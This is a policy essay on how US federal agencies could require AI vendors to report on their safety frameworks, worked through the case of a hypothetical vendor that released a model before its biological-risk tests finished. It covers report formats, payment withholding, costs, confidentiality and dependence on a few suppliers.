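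Under the standard federal option clause, an agency that intends to extend a contract must give preliminary notice, normally at least 60 days before the contract expires. For Vendor A that deadline is 30 January, so a register published on 31 January would be a day late. The notice does not commit the agency to extend, but an office that has sent one has probably stopped looking for a replacement. The contract should therefore make the report due before the agency has to send the notice.

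To use a report at award, the agency has to plan even earlier. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) lets agencies compare offers using vendors' disclosures about their language models if the solicitation includes a relevant evaluation factor. An agency that wants to count a record of late tests against a bidder should likewise say so before offers come in.

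### When disclosure changes what people do

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil examine disclosure laws on subjects from company accounts to nutrition labels. They argue that publishing information does little unless recipients use it in choices they already make, and the organisation that disclosed it notices and responds. People are more likely to use information that bears on something they want, reaches them as they decide, and takes little effort to understand.

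One of their main examples is Los Angeles County, where restaurants have posted letter grades from health inspectors near the door since 1998. Diners see the grade while choosing where to eat, and owners can see them walk away. In 2019, after the book came out, Daniel Ho and colleagues reanalysed the hospital data and attributed much of the apparent improvement in food safety to an unrelated salmonella outbreak. The example is still good evidence about when people notice information, but it is weaker evidence that noticing it improves results.

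The colour-coded terrorism alerts that the Department of Homeland Security issued from 2002 to 2011 had a different flaw. People could see that the level had risen from yellow to orange, but few knew what to do differently. An agency that receives a notice about unfinished biological tests could easily have the same problem.

The agency is better placed than a diner, because it can write both the format of the report and its own reaction into the contract. But the person who reads the report may not be the person who uses the model, and neither may control the payments. Adapting the three authors' account to procurement suggests five tests of a usable report:

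- **Product:** It names the model version and the contract affected. Anthropic's 2024 account of its late tests would fail, since it did not name the models.
- **Checking:** Someone outside the vendor's release team can compare it with a record.
- **Comparison:** It uses the same definitions from one year to the next and, for at least a few commitments, from one vendor to another.
- **Timing:** It arrives before the decision.
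- **Response:** The agency has agreed in advance what it will do, and does it unless someone records a reason not to.

### The late tests in five formats

Suppose Vendor A sends one of the first four formats below on 31 January 2027, or a deviation notice on 6 March 2026.

| Format | What the contracting officer learns | What the officer can do | Tests it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative: "We completed biological-risk testing for every model we released" | Nothing about the delay | Nothing, unless the officer thinks to ask for dates | All five |
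| Yes/no certification: "Vendor A did not fully comply with its framework" | Something went wrong at some point in the year | Ask what happened, and delay the option until the answer comes | Product, timing; comparison is crude |
| Score: 95% | Roughly two commitments in 40 went unmet | Compare it with last year's score, which may also be 95% for different reasons | Product, checking, timing; comparison misleads |
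| Register | The release date, the test date, the nine days between them and the late change log | Seek a price credit, ask about the cause, and weigh the option | Timing |
| Deviation notice | The same delay while two tests are still running, plus the override and the dates of the fixes | Return to the previous version, hold back part of the March payment, and check progress on 13 and 31 March | Comparison |

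No format in the table meets the response test until the agency adds a response. Only the notice arrives in time to restrict use of the model, but it is a poor basis for comparing vendors because a company that sends four notices may be more careful than one that sends none. The register allows comparison, but it comes ten months too late to protect anyone from the March release.

Some of these failures come from the yearly schedule. A yes/no answer works well if the question is narrow, such as whether all five biological-risk tests have finished, and the vendor has to answer it on release day. A yes/no answer about compliance with the whole framework over a year is much less useful.

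A flat certification such as "we complied fully" is easier to disprove than a narrative, so it is useful for referrals even though a true one gives the agency little information.

A contracting officer who has to rank ten bidders will like the score, but no decision in the first table depends on it.

### A combination that passes the tests

The agency can get all the facts it needs by combining four short documents:

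1. A release sheet with Vendor A's 12 release commitments, sent with the 30-day notice of a model change and updated on release day.
2. A deviation notice within 72 hours for a missed test, safeguard or security commitment on a model that the agency uses.
3. A register once a year, due 90 days before the contract expires.
4. A certificate attached to the register and signed by the chief executive and the head of safety.

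For Vendor A the register would be due on 31 December 2026, a month before the preliminary option notice. Its reporting year would have to end on 30 November to give staff time to check the entries.

To compare vendors, the agency should write a few rows itself and ask every vendor to complete them. The rows could cover the dates of biological-risk testing and release, the version tested, the number of waivers and overrides, and any commitment the vendor weakened during the year. Vendors would add their own commitments below. The shared rows would show which vendors finish their tests before release, though they wouldn't make a strict framework comparable with a loose one.

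Defence contracts offer a good model for the notice. Under the Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 42* (2026), a contract that uses the standard clause on reporting delays must require a report of the problem, its cause, the items affected, when the delay started or will start, the steps taken and the expected recovery date. It must also list the offices that should receive the report. The rule covers "actual or potential" problems, so on that wording Vendor A would have had to warn the agency in February that its tests were likely to overrun, when the agency could still have declined the new version before its staff had used it.

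### What the combination would cost

No AI developer yet produces this set of documents for a customer, so these costs are estimates. Vendor A would fill in 100 row entries a year in its release sheets and register, which would take 300 hours at three hours each. Three deviation notices might take another 30 hours, and the sub-certifications and officers' checks another 70. At $150 an hour, the 400 hours would cost Vendor A about $60,000, or 1% of the $6 million the agency pays it each year.

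The vendor could reuse most of the entries, since they would be the same for each customer. GSA's clause already lets contractors demonstrate due diligence with existing assurance material, such as FedRAMP or audit documents, according to Legal 500. An agency could accept a register that Vendor A had prepared for another agency and ask only for the facts about its own contract.

Reading the documents takes less time than writing them. If an official spends 15 minutes on each row, five hours on each notice and ten hours before the option, the total is 50 hours a year per vendor. An agency with ten such vendors would need about 500 hours, roughly a quarter of one person's working year.

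An outside review at the lowest of the four levels that Brundage and colleagues describe would cost five to ten times as much as Vendor A's paperwork, and it might miss the delay. One agency should not pay for that alone, but several could share the cost, or the vendor could commission one review for all its customers.

### Tying a response to the report

Existing rules show how to connect a finding to a consequence. The Defense Department has done this for years with the accounting, purchasing and other business systems it relies on to check contractors' costs. The clause, *Contractor Business Systems* (2025), has long been numbered DFARS 252.242-7005, but since 16 March 2026 defence contracting officers have used a version numbered 252.242-7998 with the same withholding percentages.

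If a contracting officer finds a material weakness in one of these systems, the contractor has 30 days to respond. If the officer then confirms the weakness, the government withholds 5% of certain interim payments. The contractor has 45 days to fix the problem or submit a plan. Once the contractor is carrying out an acceptable plan, the rate falls to 2%, but it returns to 5% if the contractor stops following the plan. Weaknesses in several systems can raise the total rate to at most 10%.

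The January 2025 text replaced "significant deficiency" with "material weakness", the term that auditors of public companies use. DCAA's *Audit Alert on DFARS Business System Terminology* (2025), from the agency that audits defence contracts, says that a weakness under the new definition will generally be a deficiency under the old one.

The clause suits a continuing weakness better than a single late test. Suppose it applied to Vendor A, and the contracting officer formally questioned the launch tool on 9 March. Vendor A's answer would have been due on 8 April, eight days after it had started requiring a second approver, so the officer would probably have withheld nothing. If Vendor A had left the tool unchanged, the agency could have withheld $25,000 a month, falling to $10,000 once Vendor A had a good plan to fix it. That is a small sum for a large developer, but its finance department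 will ask why the agency didn't pay an invoice in full.

The clause would not apply to most purchases of AI models. It covers only contracts under the federal Cost Accounting Standards, which generally exempt commercial services sold at a fixed price, and it excludes fixed-price items that the government has accepted. The agency would have to write its own version, and it should copy two less obvious terms. Under the first, withholding payment does not waive the government's other rights, which would help if a court later asked whether the agency cared about the tests. Under the second, withholding does not trigger the interest that agencies owe on late payments.

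Vought's OMB memorandum tells agencies to identify their requirements for language models as material to eligibility and payment, to support termination if a vendor refuses to correct noncompliance. The requirements concern whether models are truthful and politically neutral, and the minimum documents are an acceptable use policy, a model or system card, user guidance and a way to report bad outputs. None of these is an adherence report, but the same structure would work well for one, because termination follows a refusal to correct the problem rather than the first failure. Agencies should also amend existing contracts, where practicable, before they exercise an option, which is when they have the most bargaining power.

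The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. Hickok (2026) objects that it allows vendors to evaluate themselves and gives existing contracts weak scrutiny. An adherence report that Vendor A wrote and signed itself would have the same weakness unless the agency could ask for the test log.

On 20 October 2026 the Pentagon issued templates for its buyers based on the memorandum. According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*, one helps the office that needs the model choose which documents to request, another contains wording for solicitations, and the third contains contract terms. MeriTalk reports that a contractor has 15 business days to answer a written notice about an output that appears to break the rules.

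That deadline suits a dispute over whether an answer was biased, where both sides need time to look at the evidence. It would be too slow for Vendor A, because if the agency had written on 6 March, the answer would have been due on 27 March, two weeks after the tests ended. The agency should be able to act before it receives an explanation. GSA's clause comes closer, since it requires notice within seven calendar days of a material change that weakens a model's guardrails. For a change made on 4 March, notice would be due by 11 March.

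A schedule for Vendor A could borrow from all of these rules:

| What the documents show | Default response | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| A test still pending on release day | The agency stays on the previous version | The test finishes below the danger threshold |
| A missed test on a model in use | The agency returns to the previous version within one working day, and receives a credit for each day it used the untested one | The same |
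| An overdue fix, such as the second approver after 31 March | The agency withholds 5% of each invoice, or 2% under an accepted plan | The officer confirms the fix |
| The same deviation twice, or no answer to a question within 15 business days | The officer sends a written demand to correct it | The vendor corrects it |
| A refusal to correct it | The agency does not extend the contract and prepares to terminate | The vendor corrects it before the contract ends |
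| A certificate that conflicts with a notice or a log | The officer refers it to the inspector general | The inspector general decides |

The programme office could depart from any default if it recorded its reason. For example, it might keep the new version because the old one had a serious security flaw.

Vendor A owes a smaller credit if it gives notice early. At $6 million a year, each day costs the agency about $16,400. If the agency had switched back on 6 March, when the notice arrived, Vendor A would have owed a credit for two days, or about $33,000. If Vendor A had withheld notice until the tests finished, the credit would have been about $148,000, plus any contractual penalty for hiding the deviation.

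Vague triggers would undermine the schedule. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) quotes the legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, saying she does not know exactly what GSA means by "unsolicited ideological content", which the government may test for. *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports a similar concern that officials could apply the Pentagon's broad language unevenly and deter smaller contractors. A specific trigger such as "Biological-risk tests unfinished at release" leaves far less room for an official to favour or punish a particular vendor.

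### When a signed statement is enough

Some purchases do not justify four documents. Suppose another agency uses Vendor A's model only to summarise public comments on proposed rules. Its staff are unlikely to try to build a biological weapon, and if the new model is on sale to the public, anyone who wants to try can use it whatever the agency decides. The agency would learn something about Vendor A's reliability from the nine days, but it probably would not change how its staff use the model.

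For a use like that, a yearly signed statement with a list of exceptions is probably enough, such as: "Vendor A finished every test its framework requires before each release in the past year, except those listed here." Preparing it takes a few hours if the vendor already keeps the records. The agency has grounds for a complaint if the statement is false, and it learns about late tests before deciding whether to exercise its option. A statement with no exceptions should lower the agency's estimate of the chance of weak controls only modestly, from 20% to 14% on the earlier assumptions, but that is enough for a low-risk decision.

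Federal buyers already vary their demands in this way. At the lowest level of the Defense Department's cybersecurity scheme, a contractor passes or fails and uploads an affirmation of compliance each year, according to JD Supra's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’*. OMB's memorandum lists a minimum set of documents and a longer set for agencies whose planned use calls for more. Desai argues that assessments too expensive for small developers would leave gaps in the market.

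The short statement is harder to justify when the model can act in the agency's systems, handles sensitive records, serves the public directly, or supports work in biology or cybersecurity. The agency should write these conditions into its procurement policy, so that each contracting officer doesn't have to judge the risk from scratch, and check them again whenever the model gains new access. A tool bought to summarise comments may be connected to a laboratory's files a year later, and nobody will think to revisit the reporting terms unless the contract requires it.

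A vendor that signs only the short statement should still have to send deviation notices. These require no work in a year without deviations, and when there are deviations, the vendor will already have written the notices for its other customers.

### Who will read the reports

Under the defence business-systems rule, contracting officers consult auditors or specialists before deciding whether a contractor has fixed a weakness. Few agencies have comparable experts for safety frameworks. A contracting officer can compare two dates, but needs a specialist to judge whether a stricter filter makes up for two unfinished biological tests.

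A default response reduces this problem, because the officer can return to the previous version without understanding the tests. Experts would still have to decide when a substitute safeguard is good enough and whether a "not triggered" entry is plausible. Agencies could share one small team for those questions, since ten agencies that each spent 50 hours a year reading Vendor A's documents would spend 500 hours on largely the same entries.

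The agency should also accept a deadline for deciding whether a fix worked. Under the defence clause, if the officer has not decided within 90 days whether a reported fix worked, the withholding rate for that weakness falls by at least half. A similar term would stop the agency from holding Vendor A's money because the only person able to judge the fix had left.

### Confidentiality and sharing between agencies

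Vendors will disclose less if they expect competitors to read their reports. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request agency records, but one exemption protects confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the exemption applies at least when the owner keeps the information private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The contract should contain that assurance and specify which parts of the report it covers.

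Confidentiality should cover the methods and detailed results of biological tests, which might help someone misuse the model. It need not cover the date on which Vendor A finished its tests, which is unlikely to help a competitor, or the release date, which is public. Vought similarly tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, requirements that compel vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights. A notice that a filter is not working should stay confidential until the vendor repairs the filter. In Vendor A's case, the ordinary FOIA deadline would have given some protection anyway, since agencies have 20 working days to respond to a request and the tests finished a week after the notice.

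The contract also has to let agencies share a vendor's notice with each other, or each will learn about the same deviation separately. The defence rule requires a contracting officer who withholds money over a business system to send the decision to the auditor, the payment office and the other contracting officers affected. The officer still chooses which contracts to withhold from. Vendor A's notice could likewise go to every agency that uses the model, and each agency would decide for itself whether to switch back.

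Agencies already record contractors' performance in a shared database, the Contractor Performance Assessment Reporting System, to inform later purchases. The Department of Defense requires its officials to note there when a contractor won a contract despite repeatedly refusing requests for certain pricing data over the previous three years. If a developer refused to sign an adherence certificate and an agency needed its model badly enough to buy it anyway, the agency could record that refusal too. The next agency would then know why the certificate was missing.

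### Dependence on a few suppliers

An agency's threat to terminate a contract is weakest where the agency relies most on the model. iTnews' *AI contract restrictions could threaten military missions, US official says* reports that Anthropic's Claude was the only AI model on the Defense Department's classified systems when a senior official, Emil Michael, reviewed the department's AI contracts. He worried that the supplier's terms could in theory make a model stop mid-operation.

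The government nevertheless broke with Anthropic in early 2026, after the company refused to drop restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. President Trump banned the company from government business, and the defense secretary declared it a supply-chain risk. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon hours later. The Pentagon has since signed up several AI companies, partly to depend less on any one of them, according to the Czech site natoaktual.cz, citing the BBC. Anthropic has challenged the supply-chain designation in court.

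Dependence evidently did not stop the government from ending the relationship, but that dispute was over what the customer could do with the model, and the most senior officials made the decision. The case is therefore weak evidence that a contracting officer in a civilian agency would end a useful service over nine days of unfinished tests. Some vendors may also conclude that the government can punish a supplier in ways that go far beyond the contract, which would make them less willing to volunteer bad news. A contract that sets out the response to each kind of deviation would reassure them somewhat, although it could not bind the president.

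The smaller responses matter more for this reason. The agency can return to the previous version, restrict a task or take a price credit without losing the service, so Vendor A can expect it to do so. Returning to the previous version is possible only if that version is still available, so the contract should require the vendor to keep it running for a set period after each release.

Leaving a vendor is expensive even when the vendor is at fault. GSA's clause caps a contractor's liability for decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order after a termination for cause. On a $6 million order the cap is $1.5 million, so if shutting down the service cost $2 million, the agency would have to pay at least $500,000 itself. To make declining to extend Vendor A's contract a realistic choice, the agency can lower the cost of switching by keeping its prompts and records in a form that another model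 can use, and by trying a second supplier's model on its own tasks before the option date.
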